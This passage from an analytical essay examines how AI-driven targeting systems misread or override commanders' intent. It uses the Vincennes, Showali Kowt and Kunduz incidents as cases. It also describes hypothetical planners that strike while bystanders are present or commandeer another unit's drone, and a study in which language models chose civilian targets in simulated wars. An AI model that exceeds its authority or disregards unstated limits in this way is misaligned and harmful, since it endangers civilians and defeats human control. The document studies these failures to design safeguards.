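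Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, described what happened next to Dotterway for *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. He said that the system could not alert operators to the change. Meanwhile, an American destroyer in the Gulf of Oman gave the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet, and a British warship passed that track into the network the Vincennes was using. When the Airbus was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the Airbus's symbol on the screen, and the computer brought up the A-6, which was descending at 459 knots.

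Cox (2018), then director of the US Navy's history office, tells much the same story as established fact in *The Fog of War*. He writes that the report Rogers received was true, "but for the wrong aircraft". He says the computer reassigned the number, whereas Rogers says a destroyer did. Cox lists the official investigation and a 2012 history as his sources, so his version endorses the story but adds no new evidence for it.

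The official timeline supports much of it. In the critical minute when the Airbus came within 20 miles, one of the ship's console operators called up track 4474 for five seconds. He saw an aircraft 110 miles away to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so the number had passed to another aircraft.

Some of the crew's false memories also fit. One man remembered the approaching aircraft being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but the tapes show the Airbus at 8,400 feet at that distance. Two others remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots shortly before or during the engagement, but the timeline never shows the Airbus above 385 knots.

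The U.S. Department of Defense report nevertheless concludes that no "track crossover problem" occurred, on the grounds that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That may be correct, but it does not address Rogers's point that he had asked about 4474. The investigators attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. They also suggested that an officer had read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and that listeners had mistaken it for the altitude.

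Dotterway sided with Rogers after plotting the tape data against the crew's recollections. In one calculation, the correlation between the aircraft's altitude and its distance from the ship was -0.293, but it strengthened to -0.997, almost a perfect straight line, when she removed the single reading for track 4474. This confirms that the reading came from another aircraft, as its position had already shown, but it does not show that the reading reached the captain.

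The timing also suggests that the reassigned track number does not fully explain the decision to fire. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator had looked at it. By the official account, the reports of falling altitude reached Rogers only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, when the track had probably already been dropped. Officers could still have been repeating a belief that came from the mix-up. The evidence that the number was reassigned is strong, but the effect on the decision remains uncertain. Rogers told Dotterway that it was one piece of the puzzle. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had answered no warnings.

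The crew of the Vincennes addressed one warning to an "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude. The investigators found that such warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the crew meant, and recommended quoting the transponder code, which a pilot can check in the cockpit. This might not have helped Flight 655, because they also thought its pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

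### A new battery

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies at Showali Kowt, a village near Kandahar. It killed three Americans and about 25 Afghans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* had reported only five Afghan deaths. Flying glass cut Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader later that day.

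An air force controller on the ground had called for the strike against Taliban fighters across the river. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the most detailed account of what happened. The controller used a portable GPS receiver to calculate the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a strike by navy jets. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees, the format the air force wanted. He replaced the receiver's low battery, unaware that the receiver calculates its own position when it is switched on. He then sent the bomber the coordinates on the screen, which were his own.

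The bomb worked correctly and landed at the coordinates it was given. One of the soldiers at the position told PBS that it landed about two kilometres short of the target. After the battery was replaced, the screen showed the controller's own position instead of the enemy's. The new numbers would not have looked odd, because two kilometres is only about two hundredths of a degree, and the change of format would have made them harder to compare with the figures he had worked out for the navy.

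This account is well known, but it rests on the word of a few officials whom only the newspapers could question. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, attributed it to one unnamed senior defence official. The Los Angeles Times also relied on officials who refused to be named, and reported that the military was still studying the incident. StrategyPage published its version four days after Loeb's, so it may not be independent, and Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* repeated the story years later. These retellings add little evidence. Still, the account is probably right, and it explains well why an accurate bomb struck the position of the man who had called for it.

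### A large building near an open field

The American attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, went wrong because of a description of the target. At about two in the morning on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship opened fire on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF). It fired for about 30 minutes, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). MSF put the number of dead at 30 in November 2015 and raised it to 42 the following month.

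The crew started with the right coordinates for the target, an Afghan intelligence compound that officials later described as under Taliban control. It was about 450 yards from the hospital. Connecticut Public (2015), citing the military's findings, reported that the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and withdrew to an orbit eight miles from the target. The aircraft's targeting was less accurate at that distance, and when the crew entered the coordinates, the computer pointed them to an open field.

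They could see that a field was not the target, so they looked nearby for something that fitted the description relayed from the ground, "a large building near an open field". The hospital fitted that description, and from eight miles away in the dark they could see no sign that it was a hospital.

The computer later found the correct building. KSL reports that, according to General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, the crew ignored this because they were "fixated on the physical description of the facility". Their distrust is understandable, since the same computer had just directed them to a field. But the coordinates and the description now matched different buildings, so the crew should have realized that one of them was wrong. The ground commander could not correct them because he too believed throughout the attack that they were firing at the intended compound.

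In the terms used here, the crew made a reference error when they correctly saw a large building near an open field but mistook it for the one the commander meant. They also made a recognition error by failing to see that it was a hospital. If they had recognized the hospital, they would presumably have held their fire, even if they still thought it was the building the commander meant.

*U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack 'shocking,' medical group says* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) quotes a statement in which Doctors Without Borders (MSF) objected that people had died because its hospital was the nearest large building to a field and "roughly matched" a description, and accused the American forces of gross negligence. When the military released its full investigation the next year, MSF asked what description the Afghan forces had given, how it matched the hospital, and which forces, if any,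 could see the intended compound. The first two questions matter for any weapon that takes descriptions. Either the original description included a detail that the hospital lacked, and someone lost it before it reached the gunship, or the description was too vague to identify one building in a city.

### Reading the target back

Read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order to the sender before acting on it, is an old protection against mishearing. It confirms that the receiver got the words right, but not which object the receiver has chosen. To check that, the sender needs details of the object itself, such as its coordinates, or a picture with the target outlined.

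A receiver can read back coordinates by repeating the numbers it was sent or, more usefully, by measuring the position of the object in its sights and sending that. Repeating the numbers catches only damage in transmission. A checksum, an extra number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption, catches the same damage automatically. The first version of Drone-Megaddon, in 2014, had no checksum, and Krishnan and Ting acknowledge that a corrupted message could therefore pass as valid.

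Repeating the coordinates would not have prevented the bombing at Showali Kowt, because the controller would have compared them with the screen he had just read them from, and they would have matched. He needed the same information in a form that the screen did not give him. If the bomber's crew had plotted his position from an earlier report and told him that the target was zero metres away from him, he would surely have stopped the strike. An overhead picture would also have worked, if the bomber had been able to send one, because the aim point would have been on the hill where he was standing. Software could make the distance check on its own by rejecting any target too close to the operator's last known position.

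At Kunduz, the crew and the commander could have kept repeating "a large building near an open field" without finding the error, because each attached the phrase to a different building. The measured coordinates of the building in the gunship's sights would have been about 450 yards from those the commander wanted, and would have matched the hospital's, which MSF had given to American commanders well before the attack. But the gunship's position-finding was unreliable at first, so its measurement might also have been wrong. And when the computer did point to the correct building, the crew disregarded it, so the coordinates would have had to reach someone who was not already convinced that the crew had the right target.

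A picture might have exposed the Kunduz error, depending on who saw it. An officer who had never seen the intended compound would have looked at a large building near an open field and found nothing wrong. An Afghan officer who had worked at the compound would probably have noticed the mistake at once. Image read-back therefore depends on the viewer knowing something about the target that was not in the order. Operators who send a weapon after a vehicle that a scout has described over the radio often lack that knowledge.

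On the Vincennes, repeating the track number would again have failed, since the captain, Rogers, and the man at the keypad would both have said 4474 while meaning different aircraft. Giving a position would have exposed the mistake, because Rogers was worried about an aircraft 20 miles to the north and 4474 was 110 miles to the south-east. No picture was available because no friendly aircraft was close enough to look. But correcting the number might not have saved the Airbus, because the crew would still have had the F-14 code and the unanswered warnings. To catch the code error, they would have needed equipment that showed where the reply had come from. The investigators recommended looking for a way to make the listening distance follow the selected aircraft automatically.

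An autonomous weapon can easily repeat the failure with the shared label. Suppose its screen shows a picture of the caterer's truck with the caption "blue truck, 500 metres east of airfield". The caption repeats the operator's own order and the truck is blue, so the two are bound to match, and the operator confirms the target. If the caption added "measured from the control tower", the operator could object if that was the wrong starting point.

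The picture should also show the other candidates. A picture of the likelier truck alone would hide the other one, which in the earlier two-truck calculation still had about a one-in-three chance of being the target. The machine could instead show both trucks without marking its favourite and ask the operator to choose. The operator then has to use what he or she knows about the target, and cannot simply agree with the machine. This takes a few seconds longer and requires a working radio link, and it does nothing for an operator who doesn't know that there are two trucks to tell apart and has no idea which one matters. (How carefully people look at a machine's suggestion before approving it is a separate problem.)

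After the operator confirms a target, the weapon also has to keep track of it until impact. If two trucks drive under a bridge and come out in a different order, tracking software may move the box from one to the other while the label on the operator's screen stays the same. Tracking is even harder with several drones. Krishnan and Ting tie each box to one drone's camera, so if two drones both report a blue truck, software has to decide whether they are looking at the same one, much as the cruiser's computer had to decide whether 4474 and 4131 were the same aircraft. That computer matched the two reports correctly, but the trouble came from changing the aircraft's number without telling anyone and letting another ship reuse the old one. Designers of drone software can easily avoid both mistakes by never reusing a target's label during an operation and by cancelling the operator's confirmation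 whenever the label changes.

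## Limits the operator did not state

An operator can confirm the right truck and still get a strike they would have forbidden. A commander who orders a truck destroyed also wants the machine to spare bystanders, stay within the commander's authority, and stop if the reason for the strike disappears. Soldiers know these limits from their training and the rules of engagement, but a machine has to infer them or get them from somewhere other than the order.

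The operator cannot solve this by stating every limit, because there are too many, and a partial list can mislead. If a commander adds "don't hurt the mechanics", a machine built to assume that operators mention everything they care about may treat the driver's safety as unimportant. It is safer to build the machine, as in inverse reward design, so that it doesn't treat silence about a danger as acceptance, but it must then infer the missing limits.

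### How a successful plan can break them

Suppose the machine has correctly identified the blue truck by the eastern fence, and its planner selects the plan most likely to destroy it. The truck breaks down and two mechanics crawl underneath. If a drone hits a moving truck 70 percent of the time and a stationary one 95 percent of the time (invented figures), the planner will select a strike during the repair. Its calculation doesn't include the mechanics, but the strike comes when they are closest because trucks tend to stand still while people work on them.

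Engineers could make the planner subtract a penalty for each predicted bystander death. If the penalty is 0.1 and the strike would kill both mechanics, striking now scores 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is still higher than the 0.70 for waiting until the truck moves. The planner waits only if the penalty is above 0.125. Someone has to choose the penalty, and the commander who gave the order probably doesn't know about it.

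The planner can also exceed the commander's authority. Suppose the drones' batteries run low before they reach the truck. A neighbouring unit has a drone nearby, watching a road for its own patrol, and the network lets the planner assign tasks to that drone. The planner sends it to attack the truck. The attack succeeds, but the patrol drives into an ambush that the drone would have seen. The commander had no authority to use the drone, but the order specified only the target.

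The reason for the strike may also disappear. The commander wanted the truck destroyed because it was about to carry shells to an enemy gun battery. Ten minutes later the battery surrenders. The truck is still blue and intact, so the planner continues with the strike.

Soldiers handle unstated limits with commander's intent, the stated purpose behind an order. A commander could give the machine a purpose too, by telling it to destroy the blue truck in order to stop shells reaching the battery. The machine could then call off the strike if the battery surrenders. But knowing the purpose could also lead it to attack things the order didn't name. It might work out that blowing up the only bridge on the route would stop the shells more reliably, even though the commander's own army needs that bridge.

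An investigator who finds that a machine has broken an unstated limit needs to know whether the machine misread the limit or disregarded it. A machine misreads a limit if it never infers it, or infers a looser one than the operator meant. It disregards a limit if it breaks it even though its plan or reasoning records the limit correctly. Only a misread limit is an intent error. Clearer orders and better inference would reduce misreadings, but would not stop a machine from disregarding a limit it had inferred correctly. The planner with the penalty of 0.1 counted the mechanics but still misread the limit, because the penalty gave their lives less weight than the commander did.

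### Air superiority over sector 7

A planner built on a language model usually splits an order into sub-goals, works on each of them and revises them as events unfold. Jovana Davidovic, who works on the ethics of military AI at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that such agents recast the commander's intent as they do this. (The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it.) Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that manage battles or carry out "data fusion", which means combining radar tracks, video, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture.

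In her example, a commander directs an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent sets itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors. When a new radar track appears, it reprioritizes the sub-goals without waiting for a person to rewrite the task list. If a communications blackout makes some of them pointless, it replaces those.

Davidovic does not extend this example to a wrong strike, but one could easily happen. Air superiority means, roughly, that the enemy's air force cannot seriously interfere with your own operations. An agent might turn that into the sub-goal of keeping every unidentified aircraft out of the sector, which is easier to measure but also covers a lost airliner. An agent that pursued this sub-goal perfectly would enforce a much stricter limit than the commander's.

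The agent's memory can also change its interpretation. Davidovic describes an agent that has recorded how tree shade altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. The next time it encounters such a vehicle in similar surroundings, it may proceed with less confidence in the identification or send another sensor to check. An agent looking for the blue truck could use the same record to accept a grey one under some trees. The operator might give the same order twice, in what looks like the same scene, and get different results. Davidovic points out that an observer may be unable to tell whether the agent had information they lacked or made a mistake.

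Davidovic believes this defeats the purpose of human judgement in war. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have a draft text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They disagree about what this requires, and some care most about safety while others want to be able to hold a person responsible. She proposes a minimum that should satisfy all of them, which is that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why a weapon hit one target and not another. Data fusion largely determines which targets a commander sees and how threatening they look. If an agent has done the fusion, choosing its own sources and interpreting the goal itself, she thinks the explanation lies mostly with the agent.

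Engineers and testers exercise judgement before an army deploys the agent, and several policy proposals already count this as human control. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide every step. But she argues that when an agent rewrites its sub-goals and updates its memory in the field, it changes so much that the engineers' decisions no longer explain the strike.

A person could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time, so another AI system would have to monitor the agent. The human would then be judging whether the second system was working properly, not whether the target was right. The Pentagon appears more confident. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates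 actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

In many cases a commander would still make the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi, which was on video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge.

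### Which agents the argument covers

Davidovic says that her argument applies to only a subset of agents, but it is hard to tell how large the subset is because her standard shifts. In one place human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for a strike, and in another it need only be some part. She applies a stricter standard when she rejects the judgement of developers and commanders because it could not "sufficiently explain any outcome". A commander's order partly explains nearly every strike that follows it, so the weakest standard rules out almost nothing. Requiring a sufficient explanation would rule out human armies, since a general's order to hold a valley does not sufficiently explain why a sergeant fired at a particular window.

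Human staff officers also split goals into tasks, decide which reports the commander sees, and interpret new events in light of old ones. Davidovic could answer that officers use human judgement, so a person is still part of the explanation. That is a good answer if the aim is to hold somebody responsible, but it does not show that human staff follow a commander's intent any better than an agent does. That would require counting how often each departs from what the commander wanted, and her paper is a philosophical argument without such data. She also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language model at the centre of Lattice, the battle-management software she uses as her main illustration.

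The argument is most convincing when the order leaves the agent many choices. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" could shoot down any of hundreds of aircraft, or none, so the order explains very little about why it chose a particular one. An order to destroy one particular truck, whose picture the commander has just confirmed, explains nearly everything about the choice of target, even if a language model split the flight into twenty sub-goals. Memory also matters, because an agent that starts each mission with the same stored information cannot drift as it gains experience, although it can still misread the order.

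Fury falls between these cases. In the California demonstration, it adjusted its vehicles' tasks on the way, but the order described one truck in one place. Davidovic's argument applies to Fury mainly if the description fits more than one truck, or if the commander gives Fury a broader goal, such as keeping the airfield unusable.

### What models chose in simulated wars

An army might hope that a language model would follow the most basic limits without being told, since its training text contains many statements that attacking hospitals is wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how often three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1) chose targets like these in a simulated air war.

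Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. After each turn, a separate "world model" summarised what had happened. Fifteen of the actions on the menu were strikes. Five were on military targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five were on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a civilian hospital and a residential city. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

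All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations:

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to hit a civilian target at least once. The models did not differ significantly in how often they hit dual-use targets, which can sometimes be attacked lawfully. The choice of region had no significant effect on civilian strikes.

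These civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. If all six countries used all three of their actions on every turn, a simulation would contain 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time. But the strikes were clustered. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 per simulation over 30 simulations, or 27 in total, and all of them occurred in five simulations. That is about five in each, and LLaMA-3.1 also averaged about five in the simulations where it struck civilians. Every country read a summary that included the others' choices, so one attack on civilians may have made the next more likely, though the totals alone cannot prove this.

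The attacks also became more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a number of deaths based on three real attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This is a bad sign for agents that plan over many steps, and a test that stopped after one answer would not have shown it. The rise may reflect worsening wars rather than weaker restraint toward civilians, and the casualty figures are useful only for comparison.

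The models were playing governments, so they had no operator whose order they could misread. The menu labelled the targets, so a model that chose the hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. Drinkall's description of the prompts mentions profiles of the countries and a log of recent events, but no instruction to obey the law of war. If there was no such instruction, the models failed to apply a limit that nobody had stated. They almost certainly had the relevant knowledge, so this looks more like disregard than misreading. Drinkall collected the models' written reasoning but left its analysis to later work, so we do not know whether they noticed the limit and overrode it or never considered it.

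Drinkall acknowledges that the setup may also have encouraged violence, because half the options on the menu were strikes. The study did not give human players the same choices for comparison, and the models tested are well behind current ones. The results are good evidence that an army should not count on a general-purpose model to supply even an obvious limit that the operator did not state, but they give little indication of how often a present-day weapon would break one.

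### Orders that go out of date

An operator who gives an order at noon usually means it for the situation at noon. Some targets stay legitimate for as long as the war lasts. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), an article by the law professor Charles Trumbull for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, explains that a tank is a military target by its nature. A bridge or a mobile phone mast is a target only because of its location, purpose or use, and can stop being one when the enemy no longer benefits from it. The law applies this test to the circumstances at the time of the attack. Like the bridge, the blue truck can stop being a target. If its crew unloads the shells and fills it with wounded villagers, a strike that was lawful when the commander ordered it becomes a crime if someone who knows of the change carries it out.

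The surroundings change too. Trumbull imagines a weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for enemy tanks. If it finds one in an open field during fighting, there are probably no civilians nearby, but if it attacks the same tank driving through a town, it may kill many. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but a commander who does not know where or when the weapon will strike may be unable to compare the two.

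This does not make every such weapon unlawful. A long-range missile can also arrive after the situation has changed, and the law requires reasonable decisions based on the available information, not certainty. But the operator of a weapon that circles all day has to predict everything that might happen beneath it in that time, rather than just during the minutes of a missile's flight.

An operator can cancel an outdated order, but the cancellation may arrive too late. Suppose an ambulance pulls up when a drone is 500 metres from the truck and flying at 30 metres a second, so it will hit in about 17 seconds. The commander takes three seconds to react and four to speak, the software takes five to turn the words into an instruction, and the radio takes two to deliver it. That leaves the drone about three seconds to turn away, which a brief radio interruption would use up. A stop button that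 bypasses the language model would save most of the nine seconds spent on speaking and interpretation.

A cancellation in words can be ambiguous. "Leave the truck" could mean abandoning the attack or postponing it, and "cancel that" is unclear if the commander has just given two orders. If the radio network delivers a delayed copy of a strike order after the cancellation, the drone may treat it as a new order and attack. Numbering every order, and making each cancellation quote the number, would show which order was cancelled and let the drone recognize a delayed copy. This would take little extra work.

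### When the operator cannot be reached

A machine that loses contact with its operator must treat the silence either as consent to carry on with the last order or as a withdrawal of it. If it carries on, it may attack the truck after the commander has tried to call off the attack. If it stops, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer.

The first version of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and communications failed or deteriorated, it was not to select and attack new targets by itself. It could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already chosen. The rule therefore barred the weapon from going beyond its orders, but did not require it to check whether those orders were still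 valid.

The department replaced that version in January 2023. The new text, which Scharre (2023) reproduces with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, has no separate rule for lost communications. However, a semi-autonomous weapon that began choosing its own targets whenever the radio failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need approval from senior officials.

The 2023 text requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that autonomous weapons will complete their attacks within a timeframe, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If its radio fails, it cannot obtain that input and must end the engagement.

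But the weapon has to stop only if it cannot finish within those constraints, so losing contact alone does not require it to stop. Suppose a commander gives a drone two hours to destroy the blue truck inside a marked area, and the radio fails after ten minutes. For the remaining 110 minutes, the drone can attack the truck without breaking the rule, even if the enemy battery has surrendered and the commander is trying to call off the attack. Arguably, the attack would no longer be consistent with the commander's intentions, but the drone has no way to learn that they have changed.

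The wording may have changed again by now. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

A commander could handle lost contact better by giving each order an expiry time and renewing it. If an order lapses after five minutes unless renewed, a drone that loses contact can act on outdated wishes for at most five minutes. But a jammer could then stop the attack by blocking renewals, so a commander facing heavy jamming would want a longer period and have to accept a greater risk that the order goes out of date.

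### Bounds outside the model

Expiry times work best if the language model cannot change them. Davidovic notes that even when programmers write explicit rules for when an agent must consult a human, the agent's language model may still interpret those rules. She therefore recommends that some of the controlling software run without a language model interpreting it.

A short conventional program between the model and the weapon could enforce these limits. Before each shot, it would compare the aim point with a boundary on a map, the clock with an expiry time, and the type of target with a list. It would block the shot if any check failed. The program does not take the order as input, so the order's wording cannot affect it, and testers can check it against an exact specification. It could also protect the neighbouring unit's drone, if each drone accepted tasks only from software that held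 the electronic key of that drone's unit.

Such bounds can also greatly reduce harm from other kinds of error. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. To use invented numbers, if it met 50 armoured vehicles and 10 buses in one area, it would attack about 50 armoured vehicles and one bus. If it met 10 armoured vehicles and 50 buses in another, it would attack about 10 armoured vehicles and five buses. The drone recognises vehicles equally well in both areas, so where it is used matters a great deal. Trumbull suggests flying it only at night, when buses are usually empty, and programming it to stay 500 feet away from schools.

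The operator still has to decide what these bounds should be. "At night" might mean after sunset or after a fixed hour, and in a northern winter the sun can set before the last bus has taken the children home. Families fleeing the fighting might also be sleeping in a parked bus. The program will enforce the bound as written even when the reason for it no longer applies.

The commander also has to draw the boundary directly on a map. If the language model draws it from the words "500 metres east of the airfield" and measures from the control tower, the boundary will surround the caterer's truck, and the program will approve the strike on it. A small circle drawn by the commander around the correct spot would settle which location the order meant and exclude the caterer's truck, but a large box would contain both trucks and leave the choice to the model.

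A list of permitted targets that includes "truck" also permits an attack on a truck full of refugees, and the program relies on a vision model to identify the type of object in view. A two-hour expiry time does not stop the attack if the enemy battery surrenders after ten minutes. Fixed limits restrict where, when and against what type of object the weapon can err, but within them it can still misread anything they don't cover.

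The limit on harm to bystanders is the hardest to express as a bound, because the law forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number. The US military has used numbers to decide who must approve a strike. According to research that Drinkall cites, an expected 30 civilian deaths was enough to send a proposed strike to senior leaders for approval during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the figure for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was reportedly 35. A human officer would understand that being below the Iraq threshold did not make 29 deaths acceptable, but an automated planner that had to avoid delays might treat the threshold as an allowance and favour strikes just below it.

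### Orders for situations that have not happened yet

A commander could instead think through the unstated limits beforehand and write them down. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people cannot intervene because the machine is out of contact or acts too fast or too slowly for human attention. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide.

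The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would run simulations, slowing down a fast engagement to discuss each decision and speeding up a long undersea patrol so that nobody lost interest. They would use these simulations to write down which missions the machine may carry out, under which conditions, and what should trigger each action. Devitt's directive would also cover the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and the records that the machine must keep. During the operation, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the matching actions. It would hand over its records when contact resumed.

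For the blue truck, a directive could specify that drones must not attack while anyone is within 50 metres, must not use another unit's equipment, and must return if they lose contact for more than five minutes. Devitt also wants commanders to consider what a machine should do when its mission gives it no reason to act. In her example, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. It could help them, but this might reveal its position. An order to patrol would not cover this, and a commander would much rather decide in advance what the vessel should do.

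The directive would also give investigators a record, made before the strike, of what the commander wanted, which an order in words does not. If a drone killed the mechanics, investigators could compare its flight log with the 50-metre rule. If the drone had measured the distance wrongly, its sensors or code would be at fault. If it had recorded two people at ten metres and fired anyway, it would have disregarded the limit or had a bug in the software meant to enforce it.

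Devitt acknowledges that her medical model, the advance care directive, often fails to improve the outcomes that matter, and she cites extensive evidence of this. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what later happens. War is at least as unpredictable, but she thinks the idea may still work for a limited set of functions, because a machine can be restricted to them and will not change its mind about the agreement. She leaves the legal and ethical limits of each directive to the country that uses it, and does not claim to have tested the method in operations.

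The number of possible situations is one obstacle. Ten yes-or-no conditions that could affect a strike, such as whether it is dark or whether the truck is moving, can combine in 1,024 ways. A team could cover most of these with general rules, but general rules conflict. For example, the drones may have to return after five minutes without contact but also keep watch on the truck until another drone relieves them. Detailed plans can also make a force slow to adapt. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

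The machine must also decide which scenario it is in. A conventional program can check only conditions that engineers have defined exactly, and anything else falls outside the directive. If a language model decides instead, it can misread the directive as well as the order, and the commander's "values" and "attitude to risk" are vaguer than most orders. Suppose the directive forbids attacks near clinics, and the truck stops beside a tent where a nurse is bandaging two people. If the commander and the lawyers never discussed tents, the machine has to decide whether this one counts as a clinic.

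## Whether to act, ask or hold fire

A weapon that cannot determine whether a tent counts as a clinic, or which of two blue trucks its commander meant, can attack on its best guess, ask the operator or hold fire. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be correct, how much worse a wrong strike would be than failing to strike a valid target, and how much harm a delay would cause.

### The firing threshold

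Suppose a correct strike is worth B, a wrong strike costs C, and holding fire is worth 0. If the machine has read its order correctly with probability p, the average value of firing is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Firing beats holding fire only if this is greater than zero, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong strike does as much harm as a correct one does good, 0.9 if it does nine times as much, and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much (C = 99B).

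When the drones found two blue trucks, the commander's words and the context gave a probability of 0.66 that he or she meant the one by the fence. If a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good (C = 99B), firing on that reading would be worth 0.66B − 0.34 × 99B, or about −33B, so the machine must not fire. Better intelligence raised the probability to 0.88, and even the mention of a white roof gave only 0.986 before rounding, still below the required 0.99. Firing at 0.66 would make sense only if a wrong strike did less than about twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

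These numbers are invented, and C has no agreed value. It would be lower for an empty lorry than for a caterer's truck with the staff inside, and the law on harm to civilians gives no figure for either. But engineers who build a firing threshold into a weapon cannot avoid choosing a value. If they let it fire at 0.9, they have in effect decided that a wrong strike is at most nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Someone who believes that no military gain can offset a wrongful death would have to set the threshold at 1, a level of certainty that no machine or soldier ever reaches.

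A weapon that rarely misreads orders can still misread several in a war. Suppose a model misreads one order in 1,000 and an army gives it 200 orders a day. Over 25 days, the army would give 5,000 orders and should expect five misreadings. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3 percent. Weapons that share a model can share its misreadings, so the errors would probably not be independent. The average would still be five, but several or even all of them could occur on the same afternoon.

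### What a question is worth

The machine could instead ask the commander, "Do you mean the truck by the fence?" Suppose the answer settles the matter, and waiting for it costs D, perhaps because the truck may drive away. If the machine strikes after a yes and holds fire after a no, asking is worth pB − D on average. Firing at once is worth pB − (1 − p)C, so asking is better than firing when:

(1 − p)C > D

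Asking is also better than holding fire when pB is greater than D. For the two blue trucks, with C = 99B, (1 − p)C is about 34B and pB is 0.66B. The machine should therefore ask unless the loss from delay exceeds about two-thirds of the value of a successful strike. If the commander answers "no, the other one", the machine can attack that truck instead, which makes asking even more valuable.

Asking the operator can be worthwhile even when the machine is confident enough to fire. If asking gives the truck a one in ten chance of escaping, the delay reduces the expected benefit by at most 0.1B. A machine that is 99.5 percent sure has passed the firing threshold, but the expected harm from a mistaken strike, (1 − p)C, is still about 0.5B, so it should ask first. It should fire without asking only if it is more than about 99.9 percent sure.

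A drone can sometimes reduce its uncertainty without asking anyone. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) considers robots that move to get a better view, since reasoning cannot supply physical evidence that is missing from a fixed image. A second pass over the airfield might show which truck has a white roof. That would help if the commander had mentioned the roof. But if the commander had said only "the blue truck" and both trucks were blue, a sharper picture would not show which one was meant.

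### When the machine's confidence is wrong

All these calculations assume that p is accurate. Suppose the machine reports 99.5 percent confidence but is right only 90 percent of the time when it does. Its confidence passes the firing threshold, but its strikes are worth 0.9B − 0.1 × 99B, or −9B, on average. It will also ask the operator too rarely, because it underestimates the value of asking.

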